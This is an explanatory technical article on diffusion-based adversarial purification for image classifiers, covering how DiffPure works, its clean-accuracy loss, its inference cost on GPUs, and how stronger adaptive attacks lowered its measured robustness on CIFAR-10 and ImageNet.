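# Clean-accuracy loss and inference cost of diffusion-based purification

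## How diffusion purification works and how its price is measured

Diffusion purification is a defence for image classifiers that aims to remove any changes an attacker has made to an image. It adds random noise to every incoming image, removes the noise with a diffusion model (a neural network that turns noise into realistic images in many small steps), and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. This process alters some untampered images enough for the classifier to get them wrong, and it takes far more computation than the classification itself.

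An attacker makes an adversarial example by starting from an image that the classifier labels correctly and searching for a small change, often invisible to people, that makes the label wrong. The most common limit on the size of this change is the l-infinity limit, which caps how far any single pixel value may move. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32×32 colour images in ten classes, the usual cap is 8/255, which means that each red, green and blue value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may rise or fall by at most 8 levels. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) ran a strong attack within this limit against a standard CIFAR-10 classifier, and the classifier's accuracy fell to 0%.

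One defense is to leave the classifier unchanged and put a second model, the purifier, in front of it. The purifier learns only what ordinary images look like. Its training doesn't depend on the classifier or the attack, so a defender can add it to a system already in use. Early purifiers used generative models other than diffusion models and usually did worse than adversarial training, the main alternative. Nie and colleagues attributed this to the generative models, some of which produced poor samples or didn't capture the full variety of their training data. Their method, DiffPure, uses a diffusion model and has become the usual baseline for later work.

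### DiffPure step by step

A diffusion model comes with a clock, t, that runs from 0 (a clean image) to 1 (pure noise). DiffPure moves the input forward to a chosen time t*, the noise level, and then runs the clock back. The forward move needs no simulation, because a single formula covers it:

x(t*) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε

Here x is the input image, ε is fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 in every pixel value, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the image remains. The formula follows from the mean and variance given in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020), the source of the diffusion model that DiffPure uses on CIFAR-10. α equals exp(−∫β(t) dt), with the integral running from 0 to t*, where β(t) is the noise schedule, the rate at which the process adds noise.

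In the standard schedule, β rises linearly from 0.1 to 20. *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (2022) gives the integral of β from 0 to t as ½(20 − 0.1)t² + 0.1t. For CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit, DiffPure uses t* = 0.1, so the integral is 0.0995 + 0.01 = 0.1095 and α = exp(−0.1095) ≈ 0.90. DiffPure therefore multiplies the image by √α ≈ 0.95 and adds noise with a standard deviation of √(1 − α) ≈ 0.32.

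The noise's standard deviation of 0.32 is for pixels scaled from −1 to 1, the convention in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020). One unit on that scale equals 127.5 levels on the usual 0–255 scale, so the standard deviation is about 41 levels, or 43 after correcting for the shrinkage of the image. That is about five times the largest change the attacker could make to a pixel, which was 8 levels.

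The noise does not erase the attack. Noise scatters in all directions, while an adversarial change shifts all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image in one coordinated pattern. A full-strength change has a length of 8 × √3072 ≈ 443 levels along that pattern, where the noise has a standard deviation of 43. Someone who knew the clean image and the pattern could therefore still detect the attack at about ten standard deviations. Nie and colleagues proved that the statistical distance between clean and attacked images shrinks as t grows, but their theorem does not give the distance at t* = 0.1. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, criticise DiffPure for assuming that clean and attacked images have nearly the same distribution once noised, when the distributions often differ noticeably.

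Denoising runs the clock back from t* to 0. At each step the network takes the noisy image and the current time and estimates the score, which is the direction in which the image would become more probable among images carrying that much noise. With a step of size Δ, the update is

x ← x + ½β(t)Δ · [x + 2s(x, t)] + √(β(t)Δ) · z

where s is the network's estimate and z is another draw of fresh noise. Nie and colleagues set Δ to 0.001, so the return from t* = 0.1 takes about 100 steps, each with one run of the network. In a check with steps ten times finer, robust accuracy barely changed.

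This procedure, which adds fresh noise at every step, is called a DDPM sampler. The main alternative, the DDIM sampler, leaves out the random term and can skip most of the steps. Papers state t* either as a fraction (0.1) or as a number of forward steps (100 of 1,000), and the forward steps are easy to confuse with the denoising steps. Lee and Kim (2023) vary the two separately in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*. For example, a defender can add noise to an image over 100 forward steps and remove it in five denoising steps.

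The classifier then labels the cleaned image as it would any other. The procedure closely resembles *SDEdit* (2021), an image-editing method that also partially noises a picture and then denoises it, so purification can alter clean images too. A larger t* hides more of the attack but also more of the picture, which the network then has to fill in.

### Three accuracies and one subtraction

Undefended accuracy is the share of unattacked images that the classifier gets right without the purifier. Clean accuracy, which many papers call standard accuracy, is the same share with the purifier on. Robust accuracy is the share of attacked images that the defended system gets right, and it means little without the name of the attack and its size limit.

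A purifier's clean-accuracy loss is undefended accuracy (the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images without the purifier) minus clean accuracy (its accuracy on those images with the purifier). In one CIFAR-10 test by Li and colleagues, the classifier scored 97.02% alone and 92.5% behind DiffPure, a loss of 4.5 points. Subtracting clean accuracy from 100% would give 7.5 points, which overstates the loss because it includes the roughly 3 points of error that the classifier makes on its own. The overstatement is larger on harder data. In the same study, the undefended classifier scored only 69.49% on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in many more classes, so subtracting from 100% would attribute about 30 points of loss to a purifier even if it caused no errors.

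The 4.5-point loss is a net figure, since a purifier can also correct an image that the classifier alone gets wrong. The loss also depends on how the defender handles the purifier's randomness. Each run draws new noise and produces a slightly different cleaned image, so a defender can purify an input several times and combine the answers. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, calculate the same difference, which they call clean cost, for purifiers placed in front of a model that answers questions about photographs containing text. For one purifier, the loss was 10.8 points when they averaged the scores of four purified copies and 4.0 points when they took a majority vote over twenty. Clean-accuracy figures should therefore be reported with the number of copies used.

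### Counting the computation

The natural unit for inference compute is the number of function evaluations (NFE), where one evaluation is one forward pass of the denoising network. DiffPure at t* = 0.1 needs about 100 evaluations per image, plus one pass of the classifier. NFE does not depend on the hardware, so it works well for comparing samplers that share a network. It is less useful for comparing different networks, because a pass of a large denoiser can take much more computation than a pass of a small one.

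Time matters more to someone running the system, and it can be measured as latency or throughput. Latency is how long one forward pass takes from input to answer, and throughput is how many images the system handles per second. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a machine that processes a batch of 100 images in one second. Its throughput is 100 images per second, but its latency is one second, which is the number that matters to a user waiting for one answer. Purification increases latency in particular because each denoising step depends on the output of the step before, so parallel hardware can't run one image's 100 steps at the same time.

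Counts of arithmetic operations, the most common measure of efficiency in research papers, don't capture this. Dehghani and colleagues point out that these counts leave out which operations must wait for others and how long the chip spends fetching data from memory. In *FLOPs vs Real Work*, Barba Roque and Cruz (2026) found that even single convolution layers, the building blocks of most image networks, took different times on an RTX 4090 graphics card when their operation counts were equal. The card can run work across the area of an image in parallel more easily than work inside the small filter that slides over it.

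Timing one image exaggerates the effect, since a single small image leaves most of a graphics card idle. Nie and colleagues timed DiffPure at t* = 0.1 at 10.56 seconds for one CIFAR-10 image and 11.13 seconds for one ImageNet image, although the ImageNet diffusion model processes images with 64 times as many pixels. Most likely, fixed overheads at each step, rather than arithmetic, took up most of the time on the small image. With large batches, the two times would probably differ much more.

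Clean-accuracy loss and inference time do not predict each other. Lin and colleagues tested one purifier on simulated web-shop pages, using its original 200-step loop and a shorter one with four network evaluations. Both versions lowered clean accuracy by 3.0 points, but purifying one copy took 45.57 seconds with the long loop and 1.05 seconds with the short one.

### Adversarial training, the rival

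Adversarial training adds computation while the classifier is learning. At every update, the developer attacks the classifier and trains it on the resulting adversarial examples. This slows training, and anyone who wants to protect an existing classifier has to retrain it. Once trained, the classifier makes each prediction in one forward pass, with no purifier and no added noise. However, the protection tends to be limited to the kind of attack used in training. Nie and colleagues cite a classifier trained against l-infinity attacks. It kept 49.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard bundle of four attacks, at a perturbation limit of 8/255. It kept 4.8% under StAdv, which bends the image slightly instead of changing pixel values independently.

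### Reading a robust accuracy

A purifier's accuracy under attack depends more on how much the attacker knows than on almost anything else. In a transferred attack, the attacker computes the adversarial image against the classifier alone, then submits it to the defended system. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows about the purifier and designs the image to fool the classifier even after purification. Li and colleagues tested both on the same DiffPure set-up with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Its accuracy was 92.5% on clean images, 90.16% under the transferred attack and 42.2% under the adaptive one.

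Most adaptive attacks build on projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker computes how the classifier's error changes with each pixel value, shifts every value slightly in the direction that raises the error, limits each value to within 8 levels of the original, and repeats. PGD is harder to use against a purifier for two reasons.

One is randomness, because a gradient computed through a single purification run fits the noise of that run, and the next run draws different noise. Expectation over transformation (EOT) addresses this by averaging the gradient over several runs, typically 20, before each nudge.

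The other is memory, because an exact gradient has to pass back through every denoising step, and storing all the intermediate results can take more memory than a graphics card has. Researchers have worked around this in several ways. BPDA replaces the difficult part of the gradient with a simpler approximation. The adjoint method, which Nie and colleagues used, recovers the gradient by solving a second equation and stores very little, but numerical errors can make the gradient inaccurate. Lee and Kim computed the gradient through a shortened denoising run, which they call a surrogate. Li and colleagues computed the full gradient, recalculating intermediate results instead of storing them.

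These choices decide the number. All the figures below are for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity limit of 8/255.

| Attack | Measured by | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, transferred from the bare classifier | Nie and colleagues | 89.58% |
| BPDA with EOT | Nie and colleagues | 81.40% |
| PGD with EOT, adjoint gradient | Lee and Kim | 74.38% |
| AutoAttack with EOT, adjoint gradient | Nie and colleagues | 70.64% |
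| PGD with EOT, surrogate gradient | Lee and Kim | 46.84% |
| PGD with EOT, full gradient | Li and colleagues | 45.83% |

The defence is essentially the same in every row, but the score falls by almost half from top to bottom. Small differences in set-up between the groups cannot explain that drop, since Lee and Kim's surrogate figure rose only from 46.84% to 51.13% when they used a larger classifier. Any robust accuracy is an upper bound, because a better attack can only lower it. The last row is probably close to the lowest score this kind of attack can produce, since doubling the number of averaged runs or the number of PGD steps changed the result by no more than half a point. Recent work has largely settled on the same procedure. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), for instance, tests with 200 PGD steps and 20 EOT runs.

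Attacks of this kind take so much computation that researchers usually run them on 512 test images instead of all 10,000 in CIFAR-10. *NADD* (2026) follows the common practice of measuring clean accuracy on the whole test set and robust accuracy on such a sample. For a score near 50%, a sample of 512 images has a margin of error of about 4 points either way. Nie and colleagues checked their sample against published full-set results for adversarially trained classifiers. Most scores agreed to within about 1.5 points, but one classifier scored 59.18% on the sample and 56.17% on the full set. A gap of two or three points between purifiers tested on different samples is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

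## What one purified prediction costs, and what it costs to test

The number of network evaluations behind one prediction depends on three choices by the defender. The purifier takes K reverse steps to denoise an image. It may then add noise to the result and denoise it again, for P rounds in all. The defender may also repeat the whole procedure M times with fresh noise and average the classifier's answers. If one pass of the denoiser takes time c and one pass of the classifier takes time f, a prediction takes

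time = M × (P × K × c + f)

and uses M × P × K network evaluations. The classifier has to label each of the M cleaned copies, which is why f is inside the bracket. If the rounds differ in length, the sum of their steps replaces P × K.

DiffPure purifies each CIFAR-10 image once, in a single round of 100 steps. GDMP, a 2022 purifier that Lee and Kim re-tested, uses four rounds of 36 steps, or 144 evaluations.

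The steps and rounds have to happen in order, but the M runs are independent, so a graphics card can process them in parallel, up to its capacity.

### Timings on two graphics cards

Nie and colleagues timed DiffPure on an NVIDIA V100, a data-centre card from 2017, one image at a time. Their CIFAR-10 classifier was WideResNet-28-10, which has 28 layers and ten times the usual width, and their ImageNet classifier was ResNet-50. The multiples in the table are relative to the time the classifier takes alone.

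| Dataset | No purifier | t* = 0.05 (50 steps) | t* = 0.1 (100 steps) | t* = 0.15 (150 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.055 s | 5.12 s (93×) | 10.56 s (190×) | 15.36 s (278×) |
| ImageNet | 0.062 s | 5.58 s (90×) | 11.13 s (179×) | 17.14 s (276×) |

The last column is the relevant one for ImageNet because Nie and colleagues used t* = 0.15 in their main ImageNet tests. At that setting, purification increases the time needed to predict one label from 0.062 to 17.14 seconds.

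Time grows almost linearly with the number of steps. Subtracting the classifier's 0.055 seconds from each CIFAR-10 time and dividing by the number of steps gives 0.101, 0.105 and 0.102 seconds per step. Every step runs the same network on an image of the same size, so late steps take as long as early ones.

Li and colleagues took similar measurements on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card from 2020, again with one image at a time. They used a larger classifier, WideResNet-70-16, on CIFAR-10, and WideResNet-28-10 on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Tiny-ImageNet.

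| Dataset | 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.060 s | 0.152 s | 0.248 s | 4.420 s |
| SVHN | 0.052 s | 0.139 s | 0.229 s | 4.349 s |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.056 s | 0.149 s | 0.232 s | 4.407 s |

On CIFAR-10, going from one step to 100 adds 4.36 seconds, or 0.044 seconds per extra step. That leaves about 0.016 seconds of the one-step time for the classifier and other fixed work. The fixed work takes about a quarter of the total time at one step but less than half a percent at 100, so 100 steps take 74 times as long as one step rather than 100 times.

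The Tiny-ImageNet row supports the suspicion that overhead takes up most of the time when a card processes a single small image. Tiny-ImageNet images have four times as many pixels as SVHN images, yet with the same classifier design, 100 steps took only about 1% longer than on SVHN.

A step took 2.4 times as long on the V100 as on the RTX 3090. The newer card probably explains part of the difference, but the software differed too. Nie and colleagues ran the denoising through a general-purpose library for stochastic differential equations, while Li and colleagues adapted the diffusion model's original code. Neither study separates the effect of the hardware from that of the software.

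The slowdown multiples are less reliable than the times. On the V100, WideResNet-28-10 alone took 0.055 seconds. On the RTX 3090, the same design plus one full denoising step took 0.052 seconds on SVHN, and the classifier accounted for only about 0.009 seconds of that. Relative to the classifier's time on the RTX 3090, 100-step purification makes a prediction about 500 times slower. The 190-times figure is therefore specific to one machine and one program, and much of the difference between the two multiples comes from how long the undefended classifier took.

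At these speeds, labelling the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images one by one on the V100 would take 9 minutes without a purifier and 29 hours with DiffPure. On the RTX 3090, it would take about 12 hours with 100 steps and 10 minutes with one step. Nie and colleagues concluded their method was too slow for real-time tasks. Li and colleagues thought one-step purification, at 0.06 seconds per image, might be fast enough for some real-time tasks.

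The denoiser's size is not the main reason for the added inference time. The denoiser that Li and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 has 104 million parameters (adjustable weights) and their WideResNet-70-16 classifier has 267 million, so adding the purifier increases the number of weights to keep in memory by 39%. Yet by the timings above, one pass of the denoiser takes nearly three times as long as one pass of the classifier. Parameter counts are a poor guide to time because a convolutional network applies the same weights at many positions in the image, and because a small network can still have many layers that must run one after another.

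Most of the compute goes to running the denoiser 100 times. A smaller denoiser would also help, since every step requires compute c. Li and colleagues point out that the current networks were designed to generate whole images, and they leave open how much smaller a network used only for purification could be.

### The most expensive designs

Lee and Kim proposed a purifier that uses every factor in the formula. It cleans a CIFAR-10 image in eight rounds: four of 30 steps, two of 50 and two of 125. They chose this order because they found that weaker noise in the early rounds improved robustness. The total for one run is

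4 × 30 + 2 × 50 + 2 × 125 = 470 evaluations.

The method then averages ten runs, which takes 4,700 evaluations and ten classifier passes per image. On ImageNet, the last two rounds have 200 steps each, which raises the total to 6,200 evaluations.

On the RTX 3090, at 0.044 seconds per evaluation, running 4,700 evaluations in sequence would take about three and a half minutes. On the V100, at 0.105 seconds each, it would take more than eight minutes. Running the ten copies in parallel could reduce the time to 470 steps, or about 21 seconds on the RTX 3090, if the larger batch did not slow each step.

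The new schedule uses 47 times as many evaluations as DiffPure for a moderate gain in robust accuracy. Lee and Kim attacked both purifiers with PGD and EOT at a perturbation limit of 8/255. Robust accuracy rose from 46.84% with DiffPure to 55.82% with the new schedule on WideResNet-28-10, and from 51.13% to 56.88% on WideResNet-70-16. Clean accuracy barely differed, although averaging runs tends to raise it.

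Part of the gain may come from a weaker test. Lee and Kim could not compute gradients through all 470 steps, so they computed them through several shortened versions of the defence and reported the lowest resulting accuracy. The version behind the 55.82% figure had seven evaluations. DiffPure's shortened version had 20 evaluations in place of 100, a much closer approximation. But a 20-evaluation version of the new schedule gave 56.80%, so a longer approximation did not necessarily make a stronger attack. These results don't show what a full-gradient attack would have found.

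Classifiers built from the diffusion model itself can cost even more. These systems have no separate classifier. They use a diffusion model that accepts a class name as an extra input, and they ask which class best explains the image. The system adds known noise ε to the image x to get a noisy version x_t, and the network predicts that noise once for each candidate class c. The class with the smallest average error wins. Mei, Dong and Xu (2025), in *Efficient Image-to-Image Diffusion Classifier for Adversarial Robustness*, give the probability of class c as

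p(c | x) = exp(−E‖ε_θ(x_t, c) − ε‖²) / (the sum of the same expression over all classes)

where ε_θ is the network's prediction and E is an average over noise levels and noise draws. One draw says little, so the system needs many, and it has to repeat them for every class. The cost therefore grows in proportion to the number of classes. With the same number of draws, a system for ImageNet's 1,000 classes would need 100 times as many evaluations as one for CIFAR-10's ten. A purifier avoids this because its ordinary classifier scores all the classes in one pass. Mei and colleagues avoid it differently, by training a diffusion model to turn an image into a picture that stands for its class.

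Chen and colleagues developed a version of this approach for adversarial robustness in 2023. It also adjusts each image before classifying it, to raise the image's probability under the diffusion model. Li and colleagues estimate that it takes several hundred times as much compute as their own few-step purifier, though elsewhere in the same paper they say thousands of times.

The two estimates probably count the classes differently. A pass through 1,000 noise levels is 200 times as long as a five-step purification, or 2,000 times as long if it is run separately for each of ten classes. Compared with the original 100-step DiffPure, it is 10 times as long, or 100 times with separate passes. Li and colleagues could not include this classifier in their experiments because it required too much compute.

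### What a test costs

A robustness test multiplies the cost of a prediction again. In the test that Li and colleagues recommend, the attacker adjusts an image 200 times and averages the gradient over 20 purification runs before each adjustment. Against DiffPure this takes

100 steps × 20 runs × 200 adjustments = 400,000 evaluations

for a single image. A classifier with no purifier and no randomness would need only 200 passes for the same 200 adjustments. Of the 2,000-fold difference, the denoising steps account for a factor of 100 and the randomness for a factor of 20.

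Even 400,000 understates the work, because it includes only one forward pass per step. The attacker also needs a backward pass to compute gradients, which typically takes about twice as long as a forward pass. The memory-saving method that Li and colleagues used also runs each step forward a second time. The true workload is probably closer to four times that figure.

The forward passes alone would take almost five hours per image if the tester ran them one at a time, at 0.044 seconds each. A sample of 512 images needs 205 million evaluations, and Li and colleagues repeated their attack three times. The full CIFAR-10 test set would need four billion evaluations.

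Testers save time by processing many images and runs together, but testing is still slow. Lee and Kim report that one experiment took almost ten days on an A100, a more powerful data-centre card, when the gradient passed through 30 evaluations. At the same rate, DiffPure's 100 steps would take about a month.

Memory also limited testers. Lee and Kim could fit at most 20 denoising steps into 40 GB when they computed gradients directly. The attack in *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) used nearly constant memory up to 1,000 steps because it kept only a small part of the calculation in memory at once. An earlier method, tested for comparison, used more memory with every step and could not reach 30 steps on their card. The new attack removes the memory limit but not the computing time.

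To limit computation on ImageNet, Lee and Kim reduced the number of adjustments from 200 to 20 and computed gradients through at most ten evaluations. Li and colleagues lacked the compute to use all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so they used a subset with 100. Published robustness figures for large photographs therefore tend to rest on weaker tests than the CIFAR-10 figures, and the true values may be lower.

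One comparison supports this, but not conclusively. With a ResNet-50 classifier and a perturbation limit of 4/255, Lee and Kim measured DiffPure's robust accuracy on ImageNet at 38.71%, while Kang and colleagues measured it at 28.13%. However, Kang and colleagues' ImageNet scores are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests that they tested about 64 images. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, roughly the size of the gap.

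A faster purifier also takes less computation to test. When the purifier uses five reverse steps instead of 100, the recommended attack needs 20,000 evaluations per image, which Li and colleagues describe as comparable to the computation AutoAttack requires.

### How DiffPure's measured robustness fell

The table below lists DiffPure's CIFAR-10 scores at the 8/255 limit by year. One score, which Li and colleagues cite, comes from a test by Chen and colleagues. The test used full gradients, but Li and colleagues judged that it made too few adjustments or averaged over too few runs.

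| Test | Classifier | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA with EOT, Nie and colleagues, 2022 | WideResNet-28-10 | 81.40% |
| AutoAttack with EOT, adjoint gradient, Nie and colleagues, 2022 | WideResNet-70-16 | 71.29% |
| Full gradient, smaller attack budget, Chen and colleagues, 2023 | Unconfirmed | 53.52% |
| PGD with EOT, surrogate gradient, Lee and Kim, 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 51.13% |
| PGD with EOT, full gradient, Li and colleagues, 2024 | Probably WideResNet-70-16 | 45.83% |

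The classifiers differ between rows, so the changes in score don't measure exactly how much each test improved. Kang and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, because they used the same classifiers as Nie and colleagues' AutoAttack results. Under their attack, robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 46.88% with WideResNet-28-10 and from 71.29% to 45.31% with WideResNet-70-16. The two lower scores are also multiples of 1/64 and probably come from a small sample, with a margin of error of about 12 points, but the drops of 24 and 26 points are well outside it. Three groups using different attacks got figures between about 45% and 51%, far below the original ones.

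DiffPure may have looked robust because it was slow. Its long chain of steps led testers to approximate the gradients, and a poor approximation can make an attack fail even when the defence is weak. Lee and Kim varied the gradient and the attack separately, so their results allow a check of this explanation. The figures below are all for WideResNet-28-10.

| Gradient | AutoAttack with EOT | PGD with EOT |
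|---|---|---|
| Adjoint method | 70.64% (Nie and colleagues) | 74.38% (Lee and Kim) |
| Shortened surrogate | 63.60% (Lee and Kim) | 46.84% (Lee and Kim) |

Better gradients lowered the score by 7 points under AutoAttack and by almost 28 under PGD. The choice of attack mattered just as much, but only with good gradients. With the adjoint gradients, PGD looked weaker than AutoAttack, so a tester who tried both would have had a reason to keep AutoAttack. Li and colleagues later found the same gap with full gradients against a five-step version of DiffPure, where AutoAttack left 62.70% accuracy and PGD left 42.2%. They suggest that the purifier's randomness disrupts how AutoAttack adjusts the size of its changes. The early figures were therefore too high partly because of the long denoising chain and partly because AutoAttack worked poorly against random defences.

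Nie and colleagues tested the adjoint gradient on a simple one-dimensional example with a known answer, and its error shrank steadily as the steps became finer. They also found that robust accuracy under this kind of attack stopped falling once they averaged about five runs. These checks looked reassuring, but averaging doesn't remove an error that every run shares. Finer steps would have reduced the numerical error, but would have required even more network evaluations.

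Lee and Kim also measured how a tester's compute affects the result by attacking the same 100-step defence through surrogates of different lengths. Robust accuracy was 46.84% with 20 evaluations in the surrogate, 50.12% with ten and 62.93% with four. A tester with only enough compute for the shortest surrogate would have overestimated the defence's robust accuracy by at least 16 percentage points.

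A faulty gradient can inflate measured robustness even when the purifier is short. Lee and Kim tested a deterministic version of DiffPure with only ten steps, few enough to compute an exact gradient. Its robust accuracy was 70.47% with the adjoint method and 35.96% with the exact gradient, so the faulty gradient alone accounted for about 34.5 points. Length contributed to the error indirectly, by pushing testers towards methods that could produce faulty gradients.

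More computation also did not guarantee more robustness. GDMP uses 144 evaluations, compared with 100 for DiffPure. Its accuracy was 75.59% under BPDA but only 24.06% under Lee and Kim's stronger attack, about half of DiffPure's score with the same classifier.

Some of DiffPure's robustness is real, since it scores 45.83% at this limit while the classifier alone scores 0%. Li and colleagues found that this remaining robustness changed little when they cut the number of deterministic steps, so it doesn't seem to depend on a long chain.

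The purifier also does much better against attackers who can see only the system's outputs. Li and colleagues ran three such attacks against DiffPure with five steps. Accuracy stayed between 90.33% and 90.92%, compared with 92.51% on clean images. Without the purifier, the same attacks reduced accuracy to between 1.37% and 6.64%. The purifier's slowness is very unlikely to explain these results, because it used only five steps.

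Li and colleagues advise against adding steps to deter attacks, because an attacker willing to use the extra compute can overcome this defense. Doubling the number of steps doubles the compute needed for an attack, but the attacker needs it only for the images worth attacking, while the defender needs extra compute for every image that arrives.

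## Why purified clean images are misclassified

DiffPure adds the same amount of noise to every input, attacked or not, and the classifier then gives some clean images a different label. Some of these errors occur because the noise destroys details that distinguish one class from another, and no later step can recover them. Others occur because the random denoising replaces those details with plausible ones that may belong to the wrong class. The rest occur because a purified image can show the right object but still look too different from the photographs the classifier was trained on.

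### A two-class example

Suppose an image is a single number, +1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, and cats and dogs are equally common. The defender adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The best guess from the noisy value is "cat" if that value is above zero and "dog" if it is below. This guess is wrong only when the noise moves the value across zero, which takes at least two standard deviations of noise in the wrong direction. That happens 2.3% of the time, and no purifier or classifier that sees only the noisy value can have a lower error rate.

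DiffPure doesn't make the best guess. Nie and colleagues describe purification as conditional sampling, which means that the purifier draws one image at random from all the clean images that could lie behind the noisy one, and likelier images come up more often. In the example, the probability that the original was a cat is

P(cat | y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−8y))

At y = 0.1 the probability of a cat is 69%, so the guess "cat" is wrong 31% of the time. A purifier that samples returns a cat 69% of the time and a dog 31%, whichever animal the original was, so it is wrong with probability 2 × 0.69 × 0.31, or 43%. Averaged over all values of y, sampling is wrong 3.4% of the time. At this noise level, 2.3 points of that error are unavoidable and the other 1.1 come from sampling. With any number of classes, a perfect sampler is wrong at most twice as often as the best guess, and averaging several runs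 can remove much of the extra error.

The error rates of the best guess and of sampling both grow quickly with the noise. At t* = 0.1, DiffPure's noise has a standard deviation of 0.34 relative to the image. With that much noise in the example, the best guess is wrong 0.16% of the time and sampling is wrong 0.25% of the time. With a standard deviation of 1, the error rates are 15.9% and 22.5%.

Many pixels in a real image carry evidence about the same object, which makes guessing the class easier. If four pixels each showed the same +1 or −1 with independent noise of standard deviation 0.5, averaging them would halve the noise and cut the best guess's error from 2.3% to 0.003%. But the difference between two classes may be much fainter than the difference between black and white, which makes guessing harder.

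In the example, deterministic denoising always ends at the nearer of the two values, so it matches the best guess. Random sampling also lowers clean accuracy on real images. On CIFAR-10 at t* = 0.1, Nie and colleagues measured clean accuracy of 90.79% with deterministic denoising and 89.02% with random denoising. Li and colleagues found a larger gap with 100 reverse steps, 93.50% without randomness and 90.49% with it.

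The undefended classifier scored 97.02%, so the 93.50% figure also implies that noise at this level makes at most about 3.5 points of loss unavoidable, give or take the test's sampling error. The unavoidable loss may be much smaller, since deterministic denoising is not the best possible guess for real images.

### Shapes survive and textures change

A one-dimensional example that Nie and colleagues used to check their gradients also helps to explain which details an image loses. They assumed that some quantity follows a bell curve across clean data, and worked out the distribution of its original value once noise has been added. Suppose the quantity has an average of zero and a standard deviation of s. It follows from their formula that the purified value keeps, on average, this fraction of the original:

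αs² / (αs² + 1 − α)

α is the share of the image's variance that remains after noising, about 0.90 at t* = 0.1. A feature with s = 1 keeps 90% of its original value, while one with s = 0.1 keeps only 8%. The purifier draws almost all of the second feature's new value at random.

Broad patterns, such as a dark animal against a bright sky, have a large s because they vary a lot between photographs and hundreds of pixels carry evidence of them. Fine patterns such as fur have a small s. Purification should therefore preserve outlines and redraw textures. The example images in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (Chen and Lu, 2025) fit this prediction. After DiffPure, a picture of food still shows a kiwi, bread and a strawberry, but their surfaces look different.

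Redrawing the details also moves the output away from the original. If the purifier samples perfectly, its output is on average twice as far from the original, in squared distance, as the average of all plausible originals would be. But that average is blurry, so a classifier trained on sharp photographs may misclassify it even though it is closer to the original in pixels.

### DiffPure's bound on the distance

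Nie and colleagues' Theorem 3.2 limits how far a purified image can end up from the clean one. With probability at least 1 − δ,

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖ε_a‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) · C_δ + γ · C_s

where x is the clean image, x̂ is the purified image and ε_a is the attacker's change, which is zero for an unattacked input. γ is half the integral of the noise schedule β from 0 to t*, so it grows with t*. C_δ depends on the number of pixel values and on δ. C_s is twice the largest length that the network's score estimate may take, and the theorem assumes that such a maximum exists.

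The proof first considers the reverse process without the network, which would only undo the shrinkage of the image and add fresh noise. The result would be the input plus two independent layers of noise, one from the forward process and one from the reverse process. A standard inequality bounds their combined length, which gives the middle term. The proof then adds the largest shift that the network's estimates could cause, which gives the last term. Both terms grow with t*, and at t* = 0 the purifier returns its input unchanged.

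For a clean CIFAR-10 image at t* = 0.1 and a probability of 95%, the middle term alone is 27.5 when pixel values are scaled from −1 to 1. Spread evenly over the image's 3,072 pixel values, that is a change of about 63 levels out of 255 in each. A typical CIFAR-10 photograph is about that far from a blank image of its average colour, so the theorem does not rule out purification erasing the picture.

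Measured distances are much smaller than the bound allows. Chen and Lu report a PSNR (a standard measure of pixel error) of 25.50 decibels between ImageNet images and their DiffPure-purified versions, which corresponds to a typical error of about 14 levels on the 0–255 pixel scale. At t* = 0.15, DiffPure's usual ImageNet setting, the middle term of the bound would allow 94 levels.

The bound is loose because the proof treats the network as if it could only push the image further away. In practice, the network removes most of the noise. An upper bound that rises with t* therefore doesn't prove that the actual distance rises, although experiments suggest it does.

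Even the exact distance between a purified image and the clean original would not determine whether the classifier's label changes. An attacker can change the label by shifting each pixel value by 8 levels, while purification that redraws a cat's fur may shift the values further without changing the label. Li and colleagues add that under attack the bound on this distance can never be smaller than the attacker's change, so it cannot show that purification removes the attack.

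### Measured losses

Each loss in the table below is the difference between undefended and clean accuracy in the same paper. The figures come from the two groups already cited and from *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (Lei, Yam and colleagues, 2024), which uses "clean accuracy" for the classifier alone and "standard accuracy" for the defended system. The purifier is DiffPure in every row.

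| Dataset and classifier | Undefended accuracy | Clean accuracy | Loss in points | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 97.02% | 92.5% | 4.5 | Li and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 88.62% | 6.2 | Chen and Lu |
| SVHN, WideResNet-28-10 | 98.11% | 93.9% | 4.2 | Li and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 81.66% | 61.96% | 19.7 | Chen and Lu |
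| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 80.55% | 75.77% | 4.8 | Lei and colleagues |

The two CIFAR-10 rows seem to differ mainly because of how the images were denoised. Li and colleagues used five deterministic steps for the figure in the table, while Chen and Lu ran DiffPure's official code, which uses random denoising steps. When Li and colleagues used 100 random steps, clean accuracy fell by 6.5 points, close to Chen and Lu's 6.2 and the 6.6 from their second run.

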